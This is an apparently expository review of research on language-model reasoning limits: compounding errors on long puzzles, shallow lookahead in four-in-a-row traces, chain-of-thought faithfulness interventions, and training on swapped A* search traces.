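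Lawsen's third objection was that a solution counted as correct only if it had no errors over thousands of tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999, its chance of producing 10,000 correct tokens in a row is about 37%. At 0.999, the chance is below 0.005%. Shojaee and colleagues tested one source of such errors by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that the software always picked the most probable token. R1 then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with random draws. This shows that unlucky draws did not cause the collapse. But errors can still accumulate at temperature zero, because the most probable token is sometimes wrong.

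The position of the first error is better evidence. If accuracy per move is constant at p, the first error in a long enough puzzle comes at move 1/(1 − p) on average, however many disks there are. At 99% accuracy, accumulating slips would therefore produce a first error around move 100 of 1,023. But a constant rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude solved five-disk puzzles almost perfectly, which requires about 99.9% accuracy per move, yet its first error typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and sometimes before move 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles.

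*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. Models had to give only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, for different values of c. The disk labels were shuffled so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the pattern fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate.

Lawsen removed the need for a long answer by asking several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He reported "very high accuracy", though from too few trials for a firm figure. This shows that the models could state the algorithm, but they may have recalled it, since it appears in many textbooks, and writing it down doesn't require keeping track of any disks.

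Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and gave the model the resulting position before the next request. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so output limits did not fully explain the failures. But the model still had to get every move right across all the requests, so errors could accumulate as before. It also had to work out from the disks' positions which part of the solution came next. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved disks legally back and forth without making progress.

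A long solution is not necessarily hard to find. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These solutions take almost 200 trips but are easy to work out, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Gemini also had little trouble with the two-person boat, with which models had failed at three pairs in the Apple experiments. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, which have much shorter solutions but few valid routes.

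### Giving the model the plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removes planning from the task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

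If accuracy per step is constant and the model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. An improvement that looks negligible on a one-step test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

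In the main experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families (4 to 32 billion parameters) received one word per turn and answered without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no more knowledge or planning at turn 15 than at turn 1.

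Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. The cause might have been the longer text, or the model's earlier mistakes might have made further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy dropped as the proportion of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

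Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning, even when every previous answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. They may also have reasoned through each turn afresh. Consistent with this second explanation, removing the earlier conversation reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason.

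The researchers then gave models many words at once and found the most they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake per 10,000 steps and Claude's about one per 2,000. However, the words can be added in any order, so a model could split the sum into parts. The test therefore requires less serial computation than 2,176 Tower of Hanoi moves would.

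Sinha and colleagues conclude that researchers should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. The Apple group, however, counts reliably carrying out logical steps as part of reasoning. Both groups accept that models can fail at steps they have been told how to do, so much of their disagreement is about what "reasoning" means.

Breaking a task into separate model calls can prevent many of these failures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by dividing the work among many calls. This result doesn't show that one model could keep track of the puzzle in a single trace.

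### Sliding tiles, where search matters more

The 8-puzzle has much shorter solutions. Eight numbered tiles and one empty space fill a 3-by-3 grid, and the solver slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves, but there is no simple pattern to repeat, so the solver has to look ahead.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 random puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The models could not run code. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% with instructions alone, 22% with three worked examples and 30% with examples that demonstrated a search procedure. Gemini solved one puzzle with instructions alone and none with either set of examples. Llama solved none in any condition. Gemini and Llama failed mostly by making invalid moves, such as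 sliding a tile that was not next to the space. This usually means the model had lost track of the board.

Rare slips cannot explain scores this low. A solver with 99% accuracy per move would complete 82% of 20-move solutions. Accuracy per move would have to be about 94% for slips alone to reduce that to 30%. Success also did not fall steadily as the shortest solution got longer, although the pattern is uncertain because there were only ten puzzles in each range of lengths.

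After a failure, each model got up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking reached a 68% success rate when the prompt also named the previous error and gave the length of the shortest remaining solution. Its successes took 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens on average, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. Gemini and GPT-5-mini reached at most 18%, and both did so without any information about their mistakes, so much of their gain came from keeping their progress and trying again. Restarting from a valid position corrects a model's errors in tracking the board, but it also shortens the puzzle left to solve.

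Schepanowski and Ling tried to isolate planning by listing all the valid moves and asking the model to choose one. A program made the move and showed the model the new board. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini usually kept moving tiles until it reached the limit of 50 moves. It made nearly 47 valid moves on average but brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places in total.

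The researchers concluded that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to keep track of the board. But each request showed only the current board, the valid moves and the previous move, so a model could not carry a plan from one request to the next or see which positions it had already visited. A solver that worked out a full solution every time would still succeed, but one that found a different route on each request could easily undo its own progress. GPT-5-Thinking's drop from 30% to zero therefore shows that it did not choose moves consistently across separate requests, which is a narrower failure than being unable to plan.

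### Corridors, where counting matters more

In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the planning competition, the player can easily trap a box against a wall. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes nearly all of this difficulty by using straight corridors, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep moving towards the goal, so the model has to work out how many moves to make and then write the same direction that many times.

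The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini (listed as GPT-5 in the methods but as GPT-5-mini in the results). The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long and ran in all four directions, and each model attempted each corridor eight times. Only an exactly correct sequence of moves counted. Accuracy fell consistently when solutions were longer than about 25 moves, and was close to zero on the longest corridors. The exception was a peak for GPT-5-mini at a length of 50, which the researchers suspect reflects memorised data.

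Monti and colleagues first describe this as a limit on planning ahead, but their analysis suggests that the problem is counting. The models often moved in the right direction but stopped at the wrong place. In a further test, GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL and a classical planner found the solution. This improved accuracy only modestly, although the planner could not make an illegal move or lose count. GPT-5-mini made syntax errors in only 7 of 320 runs. In most of the remaining failures, the planner correctly solved the puzzle it was given, but GPT-5-mini had misdescribed the corridor, often making it too short.

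*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also finds that keeping count is a weak point. Models wrote down a counter and read it back at every step of a long task. Inserting extra blocks of text disrupted the counter far more than it disrupted the work within each step.

In the corridor experiments, reasoning traces kept getting longer as the corridors did, so the experiments did not reproduce the drop in reasoning effort that the Apple group had found. On long corridors the models often repeated the same action or thought until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, so some of the failures were loops that the limit cut off.

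### Newer models

The Apple results are for models from early 2025, and the sizes at which those models failed are out of date for at least some of the puzzles. Within weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had overcome the failure on small River Crossing puzzles. R1 failed completely on Blocks World by 30 blocks, but in the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. Those problems had a simple recipe, however. The 8-puzzle and corridor studies tested models from 2025 at the latest, so their results can't be used to estimate current scores.

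Models still struggle with longer tasks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking on nine puzzles. It again attributes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to errors that compound as the solution gets longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes where one event has to trigger the next. On one set of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as it did on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a coding tool.

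Compounding errors do not set a fixed limit on how long a task a model can complete, however. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model work through MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. The model repeated each basic operation and compared the answers, which made the arithmetic reliable by lowering the error rate per step.

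## Four-in-a-row: whether written lookahead decides the move

When a reasoning model plays a board game, its trace often contains lookahead, such as "if I go here, they block there", but the model may choose its move on simpler grounds. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the future positions that models wrote about with the moves they then played. The rule that best fit the moves ignored everything after the model's own next move, and deleting the deeper lookahead from a trace rarely changed the choice. The deeper lookahead therefore seems to have little direct influence on the move, though it could still have influenced the shallower lookahead written after it.

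### The game and the tournament

This version of four-in-a-row uses a grid of 4 rows and 9 columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four of their pieces in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins. The game has far fewer published games than chess, so a language model is less likely to play it from memory. Psychologists had already built a detailed model of how people play it.

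For each move, the prompt gave the rules and the current board, and the model replied with a row and column. Chen and colleagues had each pair of 27 models play four games, 1,404 in total. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the companies' interfaces returned only summaries that left out intermediate steps of the reasoning. The analysis therefore covers the 9,696 full traces from the other 14, which include DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS-120B.

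### Turning a trace into a search tree

A search tree starts from the current board. Its first level contains the moves that the player considers, its second level contains the opponent's possible replies, and so on. A ply is one move by one player. Suppose a trace contains two candidate moves, (2,4) and (0,3), and includes possible replies only to (2,4), at (1,3) or (2,2). The tree then has a breadth of two, for the two candidate moves, and a maximum depth of two plies.

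The judge, GPT-5, converted each trace into a tree and was instructed to include only moves that the trace explicitly considered. Traces also describe the pieces already on the board, so a simple program that searches for coordinates overcounts the moves. It found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human annotator found 6.3 moves under consideration.

The annotator also transcribed 140 traces by hand, ten from each model. GPT-5's tree was identical to the annotator's in 75% of cases, and half of the trees that differed were off by no more than about one move. The two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of traces. GPT-5 found 97% of the annotator's moves at the first ply but only 84% at the fourth. It also added moves that the annotator had not listed, so the totals were similar (158 against 164 from the third ply onwards). These errors make the deep parts of the trees less reliable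 but shouldn't make the trees look much shallower than they are.

### Breadth, depth and winning

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. The best evidence that extra deliberation caused the improvement comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which played at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, the same network wrote larger trees and won more often.

The trees were shallow. Each model's average maximum depth was between 1.00 and 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78 across models, so a typical trace barely reached the opponent's first reply. In a regression that included both breadth and depth, only breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025, compared with p = 0.82 for depth). However, the regression had only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so the two effects are hard to separate. The opponents were also language models, and deep search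 might help more against a player that seldom misses a simple threat.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues cite a human planning depth of 4 to 6 plies from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). Because people don't write down their search, van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search model to people's moves and used the length of the model's best line of play as the planning depth. This estimate is higher than the depths players reported. The researchers note that the model often keeps searching after its decision has settled, and that stopping the search earlier gives lower depths. The human figure may therefore be too high, and it includes unwritten search, whereas the language models' figure counts only the search they wrote down.

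Chen and colleagues also describe deep search as the main driver of human expertise, but the earlier study found a smaller role for it. Participants in that study gained about 90 points on a chess-style rating scale over five sessions. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

### Four rules for choosing a move

To find out how the language models used their trees, Chen and colleagues needed a way to score any position. They adapted a heuristic, a quick estimate of how good a position is, from the study of human players. It gives a player credit for pieces near the centre and for unblocked patterns that could still become four in a row: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three pieces, or a completed four. The opponent's pieces and patterns count against the player. A further factor lets the patterns of whoever moves next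 count for more or less. The researchers fitted the weights separately for each language model and each of four rules:

- The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and passes these scores back up. It assumes that the player always picks the highest score and the opponent always picks the lowest, a method called minimax.
- The myopic rule scores the position immediately after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree.
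- The discounted rule mixes the two. A number γ sets how much the deeper positions count, from 0 (the myopic rule) to 1 (the full-tree rule).
- The no-tree rule scores every legal move as the myopic rule does, whether or not the trace considered it.

Suppose a model considers moves A and B in its trace. The position after A scores 6, and the opponent's two possible replies lead to positions scoring −4 and 3. The position after B scores 4, and the replies lead to positions scoring 2 and 5. A third legal move, C, would score 7, but the model never mentions it in the trace.

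| Rule | A | B | C | Favoured move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −4 | 2 | not considered | B |
| Myopic | 6 | 4 | not considered | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.1 | 5 | 3.8 | not considered | A |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 3 | not considered | B |
| No-tree | 6 | 4 | 7 | C |

Move A looks attractive but fails if the opponent replies correctly. A player will choose it unless they use the lookahead.

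Real choices are not perfectly consistent, so each rule predicts probabilities. If V is the value that a rule gives to a move, then

P(move) = exp(V) / (sum of exp(V) over all the moves in the comparison)

In the example, the myopic rule gives A a probability of about 88%, and the full-tree rule gives it about 0.2%. If the model plays A, the myopic rule predicted its choice much better. Chen and colleagues added up such comparisons over all usable turns for 13 models. They left out Llama 3.3 70B, which produced fewer than 20 usable trees.

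The myopic rule predicted the moves of all 13 models better than the full-tree rule did. On turns where only one of the two rules picked the model's move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In the study of human players, rules with tree search had predicted people's moves better than rules without it.

The trees did carry some information, since the myopic rule also beat the no-tree rule. But this comparison favours the trees, because the researchers excluded turns on which the chosen move was missing from the tree. The myopic rule therefore always had a shorter list that was certain to include the chosen move.

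### Whether the method favours the myopic rule

A poor heuristic could make deep search look useless, because it would pass misleading scores back up the tree. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general heuristic, which counts every combination of the two players' pieces in each possible line of four. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree and no-tree rules for all 13 models, but γ was no longer near zero for three of them: 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. These three models may give deeper positions some weight.

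The researchers also generated artificial moves from the full-tree and myopic rules and checked whether their fitting method could identify which rule had produced them. It correctly identified both kinds of moves for 12 of the 13 models. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the fewest usable turns.

This check doesn't address a problem in the trees themselves. If a trace includes a follow-up to a move, the full-tree rule may score that move after the opponent has added a piece. A move without a follow-up keeps its score from before the reply, which will often be higher. If models tend to write follow-ups for the moves they end up choosing, the rule may undervalue those moves. Scores may also be wrong because minimax depends on the opponent's best reply, which may be missing from the trace. The model fits therefore show that the written tree, scored in this way, is a poor guide to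 the move. They are weaker evidence that the models didn't use what they had written.

### Deleting paragraphs from the trace

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly with a causal intervention on three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace by the candidate move it discussed and the depth of its lookahead. In a check on 150 paragraphs, Claude found 98% of the future moves that a human annotator had marked and gave 97% of those the same depth. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, returned the rest to the model as its own completed reasoning, and had it state a move immediately.

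Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns. The researchers also deleted these paragraphs in the other conditions, so that the model could not copy its answer from them. The table shows how often the move changed for each of the three models. As a control, the researchers made the same deletions in the largest branch the model had rejected.

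| What remained of the branch | Branch of the chosen move | Largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Paragraphs about the candidate move only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, plus paragraphs about the opponent's replies only | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

In the first row, deleting everything about the chosen move often changed the decision, so the trace matters. Even so, the models picked the same move on about 40% to 68% of turns. They still had their opening survey of the board, which may have been enough to find the move again. In the second row, the shallow paragraphs were nearly always enough to restore the original choice, so the deeper ones could add almost nothing.

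But a shallow paragraph may contain a conclusion that came from deeper search. Suppose a model works through several replies to a move and then writes "so (1,4) looks strong". That sentence mentions only the candidate move, so it counts as shallow and goes back into the trace. The model can then choose (1,4) without the analysis that led to the conclusion. To test whether the deeper text shaped the conclusion, researchers would have to change that text and let the model write the rest of the trace again.

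### Cutting a trace short and inserting mistakes

Tests of this kind go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues gave an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected its reasoning. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the answer after the first sentence matches the answer after the full reasoning, the later sentences probably did not determine it. In another test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one percentage problem, they changed 24% to 20%. The model carried the mistake through to a result of 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%.

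The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Reasoning can also affect the answer without making it much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers were more sensitive to cuts and mistakes in the reasoning than on any other task except AQuA.

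Counting changed answers misses cases where the model becomes less confident but gives the same answer. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded version of the cutting test, which compares the probability of the answer a with the whole trace and with only the steps before step i:

effect of cutting at step i = log P(a given the question and the whole trace) − log P(a given the question and steps 1 to i − 1)

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the whole trace and 0.6 without its second half, the natural logarithm of the probability falls by about 0.41, although the model would probably give the same answer both times. Cutting the trace also avoids a weakness of inserting mistakes, which adds text that the model would never have written.

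In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on questions it had answered correctly. The mistakes led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's accuracy without inserted mistakes fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 57.9%. The model seems to have relied more on its written steps for questions that were harder for it.

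The mistakes in the maths problems were changed numbers or operations, while those in the other sets were misleading statements, so Jia and Mu also tried each kind of mistake on other tasks. Misleading statements in the maths problems led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, which supports the explanation based on difficulty. But on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, numerical mistakes led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, compared with at most about 24% for misleading statements. So the kind of mistake can matter a lot on a particular task, even though Jia and Mu found that it explained little of the variation overall.

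A model may give the same answer because it corrected the mistake in its trace, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that it ignored the trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine openly available reasoning models on problems that all of them could solve. They interrupted each model's trace with a wrong step, a false fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or one of three other changes. In most conditions the models nearly always recovered, often after a remark such as "wait, that's not quite right". About 15% of sentences normally express doubt, and the share rose sharply just after the interruption. One model identified a passage about slavery as unrelated to its problem about a two-digit number, then returned to the problem.

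Rewording a trace without changing its meaning did more harm than most of the other changes. The rewording removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and made more mistakes. The answer can therefore depend on a trace's wording as well as its content.

Unlike the four-in-a-row deletions, *Thought Anchors* (2025) has the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning after a sentence is changed. For each sentence in a trace, it generates 100 continuations, some from the original sentence and some from one with a different meaning, and compares the final answers. The most influential sentences were typically those that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step. This doesn't necessarily contradict the myopic result, because "planning" here means deciding how to tackle a problem rather than working out an opponent's replies. The method also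 captures a sentence's influence on everything the model writes afterwards, including its conclusions.

All these tests alter the trace of an already trained model. Other experiments train models on corrupted traces, or check whether a model mentions a hint that influenced its answer.

### Lookahead that is not written down

A model could also look ahead in its activations and write only the result. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases where a model makes a mistake in a written step, doesn't correct it in the text, and still reaches the right answer. Some of the computation that produced the answer must have happened outside the written steps. In four-in-a-row, a model might detect in a single forward pass that a move allows a winning reply, and reject the move without mentioning the reply. The extracted tree would show no lookahead. The myopic rule might still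 predict the choice, because its heuristic counts the opponent's unblocked lines of three.

The myopic rule can therefore describe a model's choices without describing how the model computed them. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes both corrupting reasoning steps and measuring the model's internal states, which could help to determine whether the rule also describes the computation.

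If the models do ignore their deeper lookahead, one possible explanation is that their predictions of future positions become less reliable with each ply, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Errors would then compound, as they do in long puzzle solutions, and relying on the deepest positions could make the models play worse. The failures to track the board in the sliding-tile puzzles make this plausible. Two other explanations are that transformers are poor at passing values back through a tree spread over a long text, and that the models have learned to respond to obvious threats instead.

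Novices may be a fairer comparison for language models than practised players. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts a model of intuitive players with an expert model of four-in-a-row that searches about five plies deep. Chen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people new to a game also rely on quick, shallow simulation. Unlike these people, the language models sometimes write out deep lines of play that seem not to affect their choice of move.

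Four-in-a-row often rewards spotting a threat one move ahead, so the result may not carry over to games or tasks where the best move looks bad at first. The analysis also leaves out every model whose developer hides the full trace. Researchers outside the companies can't repeat it on those models, because a summary of the trace may omit lines of play that belong in the tree. All the models in the tournament date from 2025 or earlier.

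## Training on correct, corrupted and irrelevant solution steps

Deleting text from a finished trace, as in the four-in-a-row experiments, tests how far a trained model depends on what it has written. Researchers can also change the traces that a model learns from, for example by replacing the correct steps with steps copied from a different problem. In small networks trained to find paths through mazes, the copied steps helped about as much as correct ones, and sometimes more. They should have been useless if the networks improved by learning to follow the written steps. Copied steps gave no such benefit on arithmetic problems or in a larger pretrained model, so the maze result does not show that the content of a trace is unimportant in general.

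### Writing a search down as text

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. For each cell n that it reaches in a maze, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the steps remaining. The usual estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not explored, and a closed list of cells that it has explored. At each step it takes the open cell with the lowest f, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal.

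Here is a maze with nine cells:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2 | free | free | free |
| y = 1 | start | wall | free |
| y = 0 | free | wall | goal |

A program can print a line each time A* opens ("creates") or closes a cell. Each line gives the cell's x and y coordinates, then g and h, each marked with a c:

```
create 0 1 c0 c3
close 0 1 c0 c3
create 0 0 c1 c2
create 0 2 c1 c4
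close 0 0 c1 c2
close 0 2 c1 c4
create 1 2 c2 c3
close 1 2 c2 c3
create 2 2 c3 c2
close 2 2 c3 c2
create 2 1 c4 c1
close 2 1 c4 c1
create 2 0 c5 c0
close 2 0 c5 c0
```

The cell below the start has f = 3 and the cell above it has f = 5, so A* tries the cell below first. That cell is a dead end, so the search then goes up and around the wall. The final path is (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2), (2,1), (2,0).

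A validator replays the trace and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if a line is malformed, opens a wall or closes a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never closes the goal, or that leads to a different path from the model's answer. A separate check covers only the path, which must move between adjacent free cells and end at the goal. Suppose a model leaves out the line "create 0 2 c1 c4" but writes everything else correctly. Its trace is invalid because it closes a cell it never opened, but its path is still correct.

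### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The networks had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and had never seen ordinary language. Some learned from mazes and their correct paths alone. Others also learned to write the A* trace before the path. A third group learned from shuffled traces, so each maze came with its own correct path but a trace from an unrelated maze.

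Each training set had 500,000 mazes from one of two generators. Wilson's algorithm makes corridors without loops. The Searchformer generator, named after an earlier study, places walls at random, which leaves loops. The researchers tested each network on 1,000 mazes from each of these two generators and three others: Kruskal, DFS and Drunkard's Walk. Kruskal and DFS mazes also have no loops, and Drunkard's Walk mazes resemble caves. The table shows the percentage of correct paths.

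| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

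The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they matched or beat the networks trained on correct traces in almost every comparison. The Searchformer result was similar when the researchers repeated the training with different starting weights or shuffled the traces differently. However, they don't report results for a network trained on Searchformer mazes without traces, so it is unclear how much the swapped traces contributed to the 89.1%.

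The researchers also mixed correct traces with swapped, irrelevant ones in smaller training sets of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell when only some of the traces were irrelevant and recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. A network trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore their content when it writes the path, but one trained on a mixture has no way to distinguish the traces it should use.

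### Correct paths after invalid traces

Even the networks trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. The network trained on Wilson mazes did this in 2.3% of its correct answers on new Wilson mazes and 8% of those on DFS mazes. For the network trained on Searchformer mazes, the share ranged from 7% to 19%.

Correct paths followed invalid traces much more often on harder problems. The researchers trained another network on mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes of the same difficulty, and 12% of its correct paths followed an invalid trace. It solved 16.2% of mazes whose A* traces were 4,000 to 4,500 tokens long, and 48% of its correct paths followed an invalid trace.

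But an invalid trace may still have been useful, because the validator rejects a trace of several thousand tokens for a single malformed line. Malformed lines were the most common first error, accounting for 36% of the Wilson-trained network's traces, counting both right and wrong answers. In another 8%, the trace obeyed the rules of A* but led to a different path from the one the network gave. These 8% are better evidence that the network did not simply take its answer from the trace.

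Trace length was also an unreliable sign of how much work a maze required. The Wilson-trained network wrote longer traces when A* needed longer ones on Wilson mazes (rank correlation 0.98), but there was almost no such relationship on Searchformer mazes (0.02). *Performative Thinking?* (2025), by members of the same group, describes a test on 100 open grids with no maze. The network solved five, and often wrote until it ran out of space.

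### What irrelevant steps could contribute

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that intermediate tokens can improve a model's answers without having the meaning a reader sees in them, but they do not claim that the tokens always lack that meaning. In *Position* (2025), the same group argues that researchers should stop describing such tokens as reasoning or thinking.

That does not explain why irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%. They may be good training material, since a trace from another maze still shows which cells are adjacent and how distances work, and gives the network far more text to learn from than a path alone. Writing a long trace may also help by giving the network more forward passes to work on the real maze in its activations. A network trained to write equally long filler would get the extra forward passes without the useful training material, but the maze experiments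 did not include one.

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that the tokens act as an addition to the prompt that happens to make a correct answer more likely, whether or not people can interpret it. *State over Tokens* (2025) instead treats the tokens as a memory between forward passes, and adds that the English meaning of the text may be a poor guide to what they store. The memory explanation fits the gains from correct traces better than the gains from swapped ones. A swapped trace has no connection to the maze, so training does not encourage the network to store information about the maze there.

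The result also depends on the model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* traces written in formulaic English. The table again gives the percentage of correct paths.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
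| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers see this as largely consistent with their main result, because the model solved only about 1% of Wilson mazes before fine-tuning and reached high accuracy after fine-tuning with swapped traces. But it did slightly better on those mazes when fine-tuned without traces. Swapped traces added nothing on four of the five kinds of maze and half a point on the fifth, while correct traces gave a clear advantage on DFS mazes. The researchers point out that the pretraining data may have included maze problems. But the model's score without traces suggests that the small network scored 10% because the task is hard to learn from paths alone, not because of a general limit on what a transformer can do without a trace.

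### Arithmetic problems with more steps

The closest follow-up is a study of school arithmetic by a group that includes two of the maze researchers. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 124 million parameters from scratch on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. A problem might be to find the number of organs per salt marsh, given how many manatees live in each marsh and how many organs of each type a manatee has. Each sentence of the trace works out one quantity, modulo 23. The generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every step.

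Training problems needed up to 15 operations. The researchers scrambled the words in the first part of some traces and left the remaining sentences intact. A network that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
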